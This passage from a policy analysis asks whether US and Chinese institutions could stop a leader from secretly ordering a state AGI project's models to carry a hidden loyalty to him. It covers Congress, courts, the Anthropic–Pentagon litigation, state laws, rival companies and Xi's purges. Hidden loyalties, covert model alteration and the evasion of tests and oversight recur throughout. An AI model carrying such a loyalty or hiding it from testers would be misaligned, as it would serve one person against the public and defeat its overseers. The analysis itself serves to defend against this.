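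The slim majority lasted only a day. The Senate rejected another Iran measure the next evening, after what i24NEWS's *Republicans reverse vote blocking senate measure to limit Trump's Iran war power* (2026) describes as a tense interaction with the White House. Two Republican senators had changed sides, even though Trump had no power to dismiss them.

The House passed further resolutions in July and September, but the Senate rejected each attempt to do the same. In July Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said he would propose suing the administration, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. In November, two weeks after an election in which the unpopular war had hurt the Republicans, the Senate again rejected a measure to limit Trump's war powers, by 51 to 48, according to Al Jazeera's *Senate Republicans in US reject measure to limit Trump's war powers*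 (2026).

This may not fully apply to the test order, because many Republicans thought the war was right, or at least did not want to undercut a president in the middle of it. An order that made the government's AI obey one person would have fewer sincere defenders. It would also threaten every member of Congress, including the president's allies, since a president with that kind of control might no longer need them. More Republicans would probably oppose the president if they believed the reports. But the White House would deny the order or call it a defence against sabotage, and members who wanted to stay loyal would have an excuse to believe the White House.

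### Congress from January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) attributes the Senate win to voters' frustration with Trump. When the new Congress meets on 3 January, the Senate will have 54 Democrats, two independents who usually vote with them, and 44 Republicans. Democrats will have 260 to 262 seats in the House, depending on the last results.

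These majorities are comfortable but too small to overcome a filibuster or a veto, as *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (Anderson, 2026) points out. Anderson expects Democrats to look for bills that Trump would be reluctant to veto, and to need some Republican votes even then. The table is based on every member voting and the independents siding with the Democrats.

| Action | Votes needed | Democrats' position |
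|---|---|---|
| Issue a subpoena | A committee's chair or majority | Enough |
| Refuse money | A majority in either chamber | Enough in both |
| Reject a nominee | A majority in the Senate | Enough |
| Pass a bill | A majority in the House and usually 60 senators | 4 senators short |
| Override a veto | 290 representatives and 67 senators | 28 to 30 representatives and 11 senators short |
| Remove the president | A majority in the House and 67 senators | 11 senators short |

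Democrats will thus be able to investigate and withhold their votes, but not to impose rules on their own. This is still a large change, because a president who wants tens of billions of dollars for an AGI project will need those votes. In return, Democrats could demand a statute that provides for inspectors and limits who controls the models. Congress will have much less to bargain with once the data centres are running.

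Someone would also have to understand what the project was doing. The Center for American Progress paper *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a committee of both chambers to address the danger of AI systems that do AI research. The same committee could also watch a state-run project. To do more than hold hearings, it would need its own technical staff and a legal right to information it had not requested, as the atomic energy committee had. It would also need to see the models' instructions and training records, because a summary from the project's director would leave out the test order.

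### The test order in Congress

The president cannot dismiss members of Congress, and from January most of them will belong to the opposing party. But if the president had given the order in 2026, fellow Republicans would have chaired every committee that could investigate it.

The weak point is that Congress may not know about the order, which needs no new money, statute or nominee and so would not ordinarily come before it. An engineer or the security official would have to report it. Inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, can pass on such a complaint, but Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. The complaint can also be delayed. In August 2019 an intelligence officer reported that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The acting director of national intelligence at first withheld the complaint, and it took more than six weeks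 to reach the congressional intelligence committees. After a similar delay, the altered models might already be in use.

Congress has the legal power to ban what the order does, but a ban would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Refusing money would not stop a training run the project had already paid for. Congress could still threaten to cut the project's next budget, but a president who planned to rely on the models for everything might not care.

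The director and the engineers are the people who would have to obey. Because the president can dismiss the director, the director would probably follow the White House until a court or a new law required otherwise. A subpoenaed engineer, however, has a lawful reason to tell a committee what she knows, even if the president wants her to keep quiet. A few engineers who refused to continue could also delay the training run while Congress argued.

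Congress can act quickly. It took three days to authorise force against those responsible for the attacks of 11 September 2001. But a president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes further votes. A few weeks would be enough only if Congress heard the news near the start of that period and both parties believed it.

Congress alone would probably not stop the test order. If it did, the most likely way would be for a committee chair from the opposing party to get an engineer to testify early, and for senators from the president's own party to then revolt. Congress's greatest difficulty would be learning of the order in time. Even if it found out in time, it would struggle to find the two-thirds majorities it needs to overrule a president who refused to back down.

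## The United States: courts, state governments and companies

Federal judges hold office for life, so a president cannot dismiss them, and they can order officials to stop carrying out an unlawful policy. State governments and private AI companies are also outside the president's chain of command. A 2026 dispute between the Trump administration and Anthropic, one of the three leading American AI companies, shows how well some of these checks work for military AI.

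### What a court needs

A court can rule only if somebody sues, and that person needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court order could cure. Secrecy can make an injury impossible to prove. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (February 2013), the Supreme Court denied standing to lawyers and journalists who believed that the government was intercepting their calls but could not show it. Four months later Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, leaked an order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' call records under a different surveillance programme. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could sue, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that programme illegal, nine years after the government began collecting records under the same law.

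The court also needs a government action it can review. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for challenging federal agencies, covers their final decisions but not the president's actions. Judges usually work around this limit by forbidding agencies to carry out a president's order.

A court can stop a government act only if the act breaks a statute or a rule in the Constitution, and only if officials comply with the ruling. The marshals who enforce court orders answer to the president, as do federal prosecutors. In March 2025 a judge told the administration to turn back planes that were taking Venezuelan detainees to El Salvador. The planes went on, and the government's lawyers argued that the judge's spoken order had not been binding.

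### Jackson's three categories

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The owners sued, and 55 days after the seizure the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no authority to order it. He returned the mills the same day, even though this led to a seven-week strike.

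Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote an opinion that judges still use. He sorted a president's acts by what Congress had done:

1. If Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest, because it includes everything Congress can delegate.
2. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", and the outcome depends on the circumstances.
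3. If the act goes against the will of Congress, the president can rely only on constitutional powers that Congress cannot take away.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had passed laws on when the government could take over private property, and Truman had not followed them.

A president who wanted to take over an AI company would probably look first to the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work, and it allows some control over how scarce materials and facilities are used. It also let the president requisition property until Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. It is less clear whether the Act covers an order to retrain a model. The rules under the Act let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and the company could argue that a model without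 its usual safeguards is a different product.

| What the president does | Jackson's category | Likely result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the Act to get first call on a company's data centres | First | Upheld |
| Uses the Act to make a company retrain its model | First or second | Uncertain |
| Seizes a company without any statute | Second, or third if judges see the lapse in 1953 as a refusal | Probably struck down |
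| Seizes a company after Congress has forbidden it | Third | Struck down |

The second category is less protective than it sounds. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed the hostages in Tehran. No statute specifically allowed this, but Congress had long tolerated similar deals.

The categories also matter only if somebody sues. A state-run project would most likely begin with a company agreeing to a government contract or selling the government its shares, and that company would have no injury to sue over.

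### The quarrel over autonomous weapons and surveillance

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop its limits on military use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

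On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth warned that he would otherwise label the company a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

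Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The government's personnel office and its purchasing agency began cutting off Claude the same day, before anyone had completed the legal steps for a designation. Officials would probably act just as quickly on a president's order about an AGI project.

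Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. The law firm Jones Walker explains that the narrower one protects the military's supply chain, and Anthropic challenged its use in a trial court in California. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies across federal purchasing, and challenges under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

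### The ruling in California

Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, and on 27 August ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished it for speech that the First Amendment protects. Officials had not called Anthropic a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the newspapers. Emil Michael wrote the four-page memorandum justifying the label after Hegseth had announced it. A day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

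She also ruled that the Pentagon should have given Anthropic a chance to respond first, and that the narrower law did not apply. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and it did not let Hegseth bar contractors from all dealings with a company.

The Pentagon's technical argument changed during the case. Michael first said that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off mid-operation, but the evidence showed that the company cannot access a model once it is running on military systems. The government then argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". The test order would work the same way, except that the president would secretly alter the model. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers already test each new Claude model before using it, and Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain why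 those tests would miss a hidden change.

Anthropic lost its argument that Trump lacked any authority to tell every agency to stop using a product. Lin ruled that the company had not shown he clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling binds the agencies but not Trump, who was not a party, and leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. A court that follows her reasoning will stop a president from punishing a company for refusing an order, but will not make the president keep using the company's products.

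Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, as he did in a brief to the D.C. Circuit. He thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought a financial risk to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of military purchasing during a war.

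On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The majority and the dissent disagreed about whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The law defines such a risk as the risk that any person may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product.

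Anthropic argued that this list describes hostile acts. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains the majority's answer. Katsas took "manipulate" to mean simply arranging, operating or controlling something skilfully, and "deny", later in the definition, to mean declining to allow. Under this reading, a company that limits what the military can do with its model can be a risk, whatever its reasons.

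The majority also thought judges should defer to the Pentagon on national security. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained AI models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. The court rejected the retaliation claim because, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not its speech.

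At the hearing in May, Katsas had raised another difficulty, as Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He expected AI to be totally different three months later, so it hardly mattered whether the current model was safe. This partly answers Lin's point that Anthropic cannot change a model already in use, because the military will want newer models and will have to trust whoever trains them.

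Henderson thought Congress had aimed the law at people who use deception to do harm. She warned that the majority's reading makes any contractor a certain danger if it is willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words suggest it had different threats in mind. In the statute, "manipulate" comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously", which favours Henderson's reading, but Katsas's is supported by Congress'sَ choice in 2018 to write "any person" where the older law has "an adversary".

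On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not announced a decision by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government said it would appeal Lin's decision, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude under the 2018 law, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic.

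If the majority's reading stands, it will weaken companies as a check on an AGI project. A company that builds its models to refuse one person's private orders, or trains them to follow the law, also limits what the Pentagon can do with them. The Pentagon could cite that limit as a reason to exclude the company.

### The tariff ruling

The Supreme Court was much less deferential about tariffs. In February 2025 Trump began imposing them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency. Importers and twelve states sued. On 20 February 2026 the court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise tariffs. Trump had appointed two of the six justices in the majority. He also appointed Katsas and Rao, so knowing who chose a judge is not enough to predict the ruling.

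In both disputes the government said national security was at stake. But tariffs are taxes, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Thousands of importers could also show exactly what they had paid. The executive, however, mostly decides who supplies the armed forces, and judges have long been reluctant to interfere. Most judges would probably see instructions to a military AI model as more like the choice of a supplier than a tax.

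The tariff case also shows how a president can obey a court and still get much of what he wants. Trump stopped collecting the tariffs, but on the day of the ruling he announced a new 10 percent tariff under another statute, which allowed it for 150 days. Hegseth gained a similar advantage by designating Anthropic under two laws, since losing one case left the other designation in place. The tariff ruling also took a year, during which importers kept paying, while the test order would take only a few weeks to carry out.

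### What states can do

State laws already cover the private companies that build frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require incident reports within 72 hours.

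These laws would be little help against the test order, because their drafters had accidents and criminals in mind. SB 53 requires a report if a model deceives its developer, but not if the developer deliberately gives the model a hidden loyalty. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

A state could pass a stricter law, but the Constitution makes federal law supreme. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Supreme Court ruled that Maryland could not require a federal mail driver to hold a state driving licence. States have more power over federal contractors, provided their laws treat contractors like everyone else. In 2022 the court unanimously struck down a Washington State law that made it easier for certain federal contract workers at Hanford, a former Manhattan Project plant, to claim compensation for illness. If the project ran its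 own laboratories, a state inspector would have no right to enter them. If it used a contractor, general state laws on safety and employment could apply unless Congress overrode them.

States can also slow a project down while it is being built, because a data centre usually needs local permits and a connection to the electricity grid, although the Energy Department has set aside some of its own land for AI data centres. The president cannot dismiss state attorneys general, and they have the staff to bring a large case quickly, as they did over tariffs. They would still need to know about the order and show that it harmed their state.

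### Rival companies

Each company now building frontier models has experts who could recognise misconduct at a rival, and a commercial reason to expose it. A single government project would remove that check. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine the consequences in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

They think a single project would make a coup in the United States more likely. A secret loyalty would be easier to hide in its models because fewer independent experts would be able to find it. The project would have no competitors to keep up with, so it could keep its best models to itself, leaving everyone else with weaker tools to resist with. It would also be closer to the White House. The president's attention is limited, so several companies could keep more independence than one project could.

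Hadshar and Davidson also set out the case for a single project. Rival companies may neglect safety to stay ahead. One project could pool the country's chips, extend its lead over China and use the extra time to slow down when AI becomes dangerous. It might also protect its model weights better. Power might become concentrated even with several projects, in which case merging them would do less additional harm. But Hadshar and Davidson expect China to respond by pooling its own chips and trying harder to steal the weights, and they think regulation could restrain competition between companies.

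A well-designed project could keep some of the benefits of competition by doing only the basic training and safety tests, and sharing models close to its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. But companies sell access because they need customers, whereas the project would share its models only because of a rule, which the government could change. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project would probably do more harm than good, but they are very unsure. They put the risk from misaligned AI below 10 percent, and might change their minds if they thought an AI takeover was much more likely, or if several companies could not keep their model weights secure.

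The Anthropic dispute supports only part of their argument. Competition made it easier for the Pentagon to punish a refusal. Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. But employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which would have been much harder for staff of a single government project.

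Rivals are therefore better at exposing misconduct than at preventing the government from finding someone willing to carry it out. If there were only one project, its engineers would be harder to replace, and their refusal would be a bigger obstacle. But the test order depends on secrecy, so losing outside experts would probably weaken the check on the government more than this would strengthen it. Even now, those experts cannot test another company's classified models. Congress could make them a much stronger check by requiring security-cleared engineers from a rival company to test every model before the government uses it.

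### The test order in the United States

Suppose a company is training the models under contract, and one of its engineers takes the president's order to the company's lawyers. The company can sue if it refuses and the White House retaliates. A judge can issue a temporary order within hours, and Judge Lin took 17 days to suspend the measures against Anthropic. If the company goes along with the order, or the engineers work directly for the government, probably no one would both know about the order and have standing to sue.

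The judge would then need to find a law that the order broke. No statute plainly forbids training a model to put the president's instructions first, so the order would probably fall into Jackson's second category. Once in use, the models might illegally ignore a court ruling or overrule an official whom Congress had authorized to make a decision, but by then the president might have captured the project. A law limiting who may give the models orders would move the order into the third category, where presidents usually lose.

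Three other rules help the president. The government can ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, which sometimes ends the case. The president can dismiss a department head who refuses to carry out the order. The law protects whistleblowers who take classified information to an inspector general or Congress, but not those who take it to a journalist.

The government might not comply with a court order, though the recent evidence is mildly encouraging. It obeyed Lin's first order for more than five months while it continued to fight the case. But removal of the hidden loyalty would be harder to verify than an agency's restored access to Claude, which anyone can see. The project's director could falsely tell a judge that the loyalty was gone, so the court would have to send in its own engineers to check.

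The United States would probably not stop the test order. The president could rely on secrecy, and the few people who knew of the order would risk their careers and possibly prison by speaking. If one of them spoke within the first week or two, the order would more likely than not be stopped, because a president cannot dismiss a judge, a hostile committee chair or a state attorney general, and any of them could make the order public and give engineers a lawful reason to stop work. The people most likely to stop it are a contractor's engineers and lawyers, backed by a congressional committee and a court. The biggest difficulty is that nobody able to act might learn of the order in time. This difficulty would be greater if the government had already merged the companies into one project and made their engineers federal employees.

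## China: Communist Party control of the project and of its leader

China's Communist Party could control an AGI project more tightly than the American government could, but that does not mean anyone could control the Party's leader. China's atomic bomb programme illustrates both points. In November 1962 the Party put the programme under a committee of fifteen, made up of Premier Zhou Enlai, seven vice premiers and seven officials of ministerial rank. The committee could take engineers, factories and materials from any ministry or province, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. But it had no power over the Party's chairman, Mao Zedong. By the end of 1967 he had purged four of the seven vice premiers in the Cultural Revolution, his campaign against much of his own Party. One of them, Marshal He Long, died in detention.

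### Party leadership in law and practice

Xi Jinping is general secretary of the Party, chairman of the Central Military Commission and president of the country. The presidency carries the least power of the three posts, although foreigners use that title most.

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, is formally the strongest body in the state. It can amend the constitution and elect or remove the president. In practice, its nearly 3,000 deputies meet for about a week each March to approve what the Party has decided. Brookings' *Purges, personnel, and policy* (2025) calls it a rubber-stamp legislature and says the Party's Central Committee settles the outline of the five-year plan in October, then the deputies approve the plan the following March. The deputies have never voted down a government bill. They came closest in April 1992, when about a third of them declined to support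 the Three Gorges Dam, which the government went on to build.

Courts are an even weaker check. They cannot strike down a statute, and only the legislature's standing committee may interpret the constitution. Citizens can sue government agencies, and sometimes win, but they cannot sue over acts of state in national defence, or sue Party bodies, which do not count as government agencies. Even if a plaintiff had standing, a judge could not review an order from the general secretary. Party committees supervise judges, prosecutors and the police. In January 2017 Zhou Qiang, then China's chief justice, told judges to resist "judicial independence" as a mistaken Western idea.

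The armed forces belong to the Party. The Central Military Commission commands them, and under the chairman responsibility system, its chairman makes the final decision on all important matters. The Party and the state each have a Central Military Commission, but the same people sit on both, so the state's commission does not check the Party's. If the commission ran an AGI project, as it runs much military research, civilian ministers would have no right to inspect the project.

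### How the Party would run an AGI project

The most likely civilian home for a project is the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body created in March 2023. It sets research priorities, and the science ministry does its staff work. Its head is Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier who used to run Xi's private office. The Party publishes very little about the commission's meetings or members.

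In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so officials, that China should make full use of its "new system for mobilizing resources nationwide" to develop AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). Chinese officials trace that system back to the bomb programme. Using it for AGI could mean moving chips and researchers from a dozen competing companies into one laboratory.

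The companies would find it hard to refuse the Party. Any company with at least three Party members is supposed to have a Party cell, and the law requires the company to support the cell's activities. In state-owned companies, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. Cells in private companies are often not very active and spend much of their time on study sessions, but they give the Party a contact inside the company who knows the staff.

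State bodies also buy very small stakes, known as golden shares, in private companies. In April 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which now makes the popular chatbot Doubao. The stake allowed the fund to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

Chinese regulators can act quickly against a company without owning it. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised the country's financial regulators in a speech. His payments company, Ant Group, was preparing what would have been the largest share sale in history. The regulators halted it ten days after the speech, and Ma did not sue.

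The government also wants more control over which technology leaves the country. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public. Companies would have to tell the ministry what they planned to export, so officials would learn more about what each company had built.

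The Party's own investigators are its most powerful instrument. They can enter any ministry, company or laboratory, and can hold a suspect for months without a lawyer. An American congressional committee would not have that kind of access to an AGI project. Since Xi took power in late 2012, the investigators have punished 7.9 million people, including more than 960 senior officials, according to NPR's *Key takeaways from this week's political meeting in Beijing* (2026). But they answer to the Party's leadership, and no one has ever used them against a sitting general secretary.

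### What the minister of state security fears

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, runs China's main intelligence agency and secret police, and once worked under Xi in Zhejiang province. On 13 September 2026 he published a long article on AI in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The first of the six risks he listed was that AI was "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security", in the translation quoted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026).

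Political security is the Party's term for keeping itself in power. Chen worried about "hostile forces" using generative AI to invent political rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply and in bulk. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, a partial translation of the article with an introduction, explains that volume matters because China's censors are used to people who copy and paste, while the accounts in an AI network could each write something different and persuasive and pass for human, at almost no cost.

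The other risks Chen named were cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, foreign restrictions on technology, the use of algorithms to govern society, and AI in war. He wanted stronger security reviews, a national platform to monitor AI risks, and laws covering everything from research to use, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). In *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), Puel notes that Chinese technology executives and leaders said little about runaway AI that month, while their American counterparts were calling for a slowdown. He thinks the Party worries most about losing political control.

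The six risks do not include a Chinese leader turning AI against his own colleagues, which a serving minister would be unlikely to raise in print. Chen's proposals could still affect the test order by accident, because officials who examine the project's models for foreign sabotage might find a hidden loyalty to Xi's office. They would then have to decide whom to tell, and their minister owes his post to Xi.

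### What used to limit Chinese leaders

After Mao died in 1976, the Party leaders who had survived his rule wanted to prevent anyone from treating them that way again. Deng Xiaoping, who dominated Chinese politics from the end of 1978, criticised the concentration of power in one person and encouraged the top leaders to make decisions together. The constitution of 1982 limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. Later leaders added informal customs, such as retiring from the top jobs at about 68. Jiang Zemin handed his posts to Hu Jintao between 2002 and 2005, and Hu handed them to Xi in 2012 and 2013.

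The written term limit covered only the presidency, never the posts of general secretary or chairman of the Central Military Commission, so a president who stepped down on time could have kept most of his power. Even so, the limit set a date by which everyone expected a new leader.

The public first learned of the plan to remove the presidency's two-term limit, the main formal limit on China's leader, on 25 February 2018, when Xinhua published the Central Committee's proposal. The official reason was that the posts of president, party general secretary and chairman of the Central Military Commission should have the same rules. Two weeks later, on 11 March, deputies to the National People's Congress approved the change by 2,958 votes to 2, with 3 abstentions. Xi took a third term as general secretary in 2022 and as president in 2023.

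Retired leaders had more success in removing a general secretary. In January 1987 a group of Party elders helped force Hu Yaobang to resign from the post. In 1989 they brought down his successor, Zhao Ziyang, who had opposed sending the army against protesters in Beijing. The US Congress, by comparison, has never removed a president. The elders succeeded because their leader, Deng, controlled the army as chairman of the military commission, whereas Xi now controls it himself.

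Few elders of that stature are left. Jiang died in 2022. A month before his death, stewards led a confused-looking Hu Jintao out of the closing session of the Party congress in front of cameras. Earlier that year, the Party had told retired officials not to discuss its central policies openly.

Rival networks within the party also limited the leader's power. Jiang had allies from Shanghai and Hu from the Communist Youth League, and each group held posts the other could not easily take away. Xi's anti-corruption investigations broke up much of both networks. At the 2022 congress he filled the Politburo's Standing Committee, the party's seven top leaders, mostly with officials who had worked for him or owed him their promotions.

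The last limit is bureaucratic. *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of energy decisions by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, found that ministries and provinces often held the same rank, so neither could give the other orders. A large project therefore needed the consent of many offices, which bargained over money and jobs, sometimes for decades. Political scientists call this system fragmented authoritarianism. In 2009, Andrew Mertha updated the idea to include journalists and campaigners, who had learned to work through offices that shared their interests and had helped to delay several dams.

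Bargaining of this kind would probably slow the construction of an AGI project, since the data centres would need land and power from provinces that wanted something in return. More people would also learn that the project exists. But bargaining can constrain only decisions that many offices must help carry out, and the test order needs only a director and a few engineers.

### How dictators escape their allies

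In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Yale political scientist Milan Svolik explains why limits on a dictator tend to give way. He counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by insiders removed 205 of them, about two thirds, and popular uprisings removed 32.

A dictator therefore has most to fear from his allies, and a credible threat of rebellion makes him share power with them. But rebellion is dangerous and the allies cannot see everything he does, so he can take power in small steps, each of which may look harmless or too minor to risk one's life over. If enough steps succeed, he becomes so strong that a rebellion would fail. Svolik calls the regime a contested autocracy before that point and an established autocracy after it.

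Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ally's position is worth 100 to him and would be worth only 40 if the leader took full control. If he joins a rebellion, he keeps the 100 if it succeeds and loses everything if it fails. If he is certain that the leader is taking full control, he should rebel when the chance of success is above 40 percent. If he thinks the leader's order is just as likely to be an innocent security measure, keeping quiet is worth 70 on average, halfway between 40 and 100, so he should rebel only when the chance of success is above 70 percent.

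Secrecy and control of the army help a leader in different ways. Secrecy makes allies require a better chance of success before they move against the leader, while loyal commanders make such a move less likely to succeed. A leader with enough loyal commanders does not need secrecy.

Svolik thinks that term limits and regular committee meetings help a leader's allies by making breaches easy to see. If a leader refuses to step down on the agreed date, all his allies know it at once, and each knows that the others know. But such rules work only while the allies could still win a fight against the leader. When Svolik's book appeared, the rules seemed to be working in China, which was about to complete its second orderly handover in a row. The 2018 amendment was a highly visible breach, yet no rebellion followed. Some senior officials may have welcomed it, and those who did not probably thought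 they would lose if they fought it.

### The purges and the 2027 congress

Xi has since removed many of the people who might have led a rebellion, including some he had promoted himself. Before the Central Committee's annual meeting in October 2025, rumours spread that he was about to lose power. He stayed in office, and the meeting confirmed the expulsion of 11 full members and four alternates, eight of them generals, according to Asia Sentinel's *Xi Retains Leadership After Power Struggle*. China watchers still disagreed about whether his power had shrunk.

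In January 2026 the authorities announced that they were investigating Zhang Youxia, China's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, who ran the military's joint staff. Zhang was hard to replace because his father had been a close friend of Xi's father, he had fought in the 1979 border war with Vietnam, and many observers had considered him Xi's closest ally in uniform. The Politburo expelled both men from the Party in September. The army's newspaper accused them of contributing to problems that undermined the Party's "absolute leadership over the military", as The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reported.

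The Central Committee met again from 26 to 29 October and confirmed 33 expulsions, including those of Zhang and Liu. Civilians were also expelled, such as Jin Zhuanglong, a former minister of industry and information technology (黃, 2026, *中共五中全會出席率創歷史最低！33高官遭開除黨籍 「他」終於現身閉幕式*). Only 279 of the 376 full and alternate members chosen in 2022 attended, the lowest turnout in decades. Attendees unanimously credited Xi's leadership with "tremendous political courage" in cleaning up the Party, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026).

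Under the Party's rules the Central Committee elects the general secretary, so in theory its members could replace him. IANS's *Empty seats at China's plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026), a summary of an article in The Diplomat, reports that 37 of the 205 full members have been removed since 2022. Nearly 20 more missed the October plenum, though only three of those were formally under investigation. The remaining members seem unlikely to organise a vote against Xi, because he decides who is removed.

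The military commission, which commands the army, should have seven members, but only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin are still active, according to *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (Loo, 2026). Zhang made his career investigating corruption among the military's officers, and he joined the Politburo in October. James Char, a Singapore-based specialist on the Chinese military, told The Straits Times that he did not expect Xi to fill the empty seats before the Party congress.

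The congress will meet in the second half of 2027. Analysts widely expect Xi, who is 73, to get a fourth term. Joseph Torigian of American University told NPR that few analysts think Xi will choose a successor there.

Char's reading, that Xi's hold on the army and therefore on the Party has grown stronger, fits the record better than the view that the purges show weakness. General Zhang was the ally best placed to resist, and Xi removed him without any visible struggle. There is still some case for weakness, because a leader who has to get rid of his own appointees chose badly or does not trust them. IANS's *Empty seats cast shadow over Chinese Communist Party's plenum* (2026) relays another article from The Diplomat, which argues that Xi has made many enemies and may face a challenge. Svolik's logic partly supports this. An official who expects Xi to arrest him next month gains nothing by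 keeping quiet, so even a rebellion with poor odds might appeal to him. But he needs partners with soldiers, and the purges have made it dangerous for senior officers to be seen talking to each other.

### The case for constraints that remain

The political scientist Susan Shirk argued in 1993 that Chinese leaders and officials held each other accountable. The leaders appointed the officials, but the officials made up most of the Central Committee, which chose the leaders, so anyone who wanted the top job had to offer the officials something. In 2003, Andrew Nathan argued that the Party now followed rules on succession and promotion much more closely, and that this helped explain why it had survived when other communist parties fell.

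Torigian doubts that the rules ever mattered so much. In *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022), he examined the struggles that followed the deaths of Stalin and Mao, and concluded that votes and policy arguments mattered less than personal standing, damaging information about rivals, and control of soldiers and secret police. If he is right, Xi had no working system of checks to demolish; he won the kind of contest the Party has always had and then prevented anyone from starting another.

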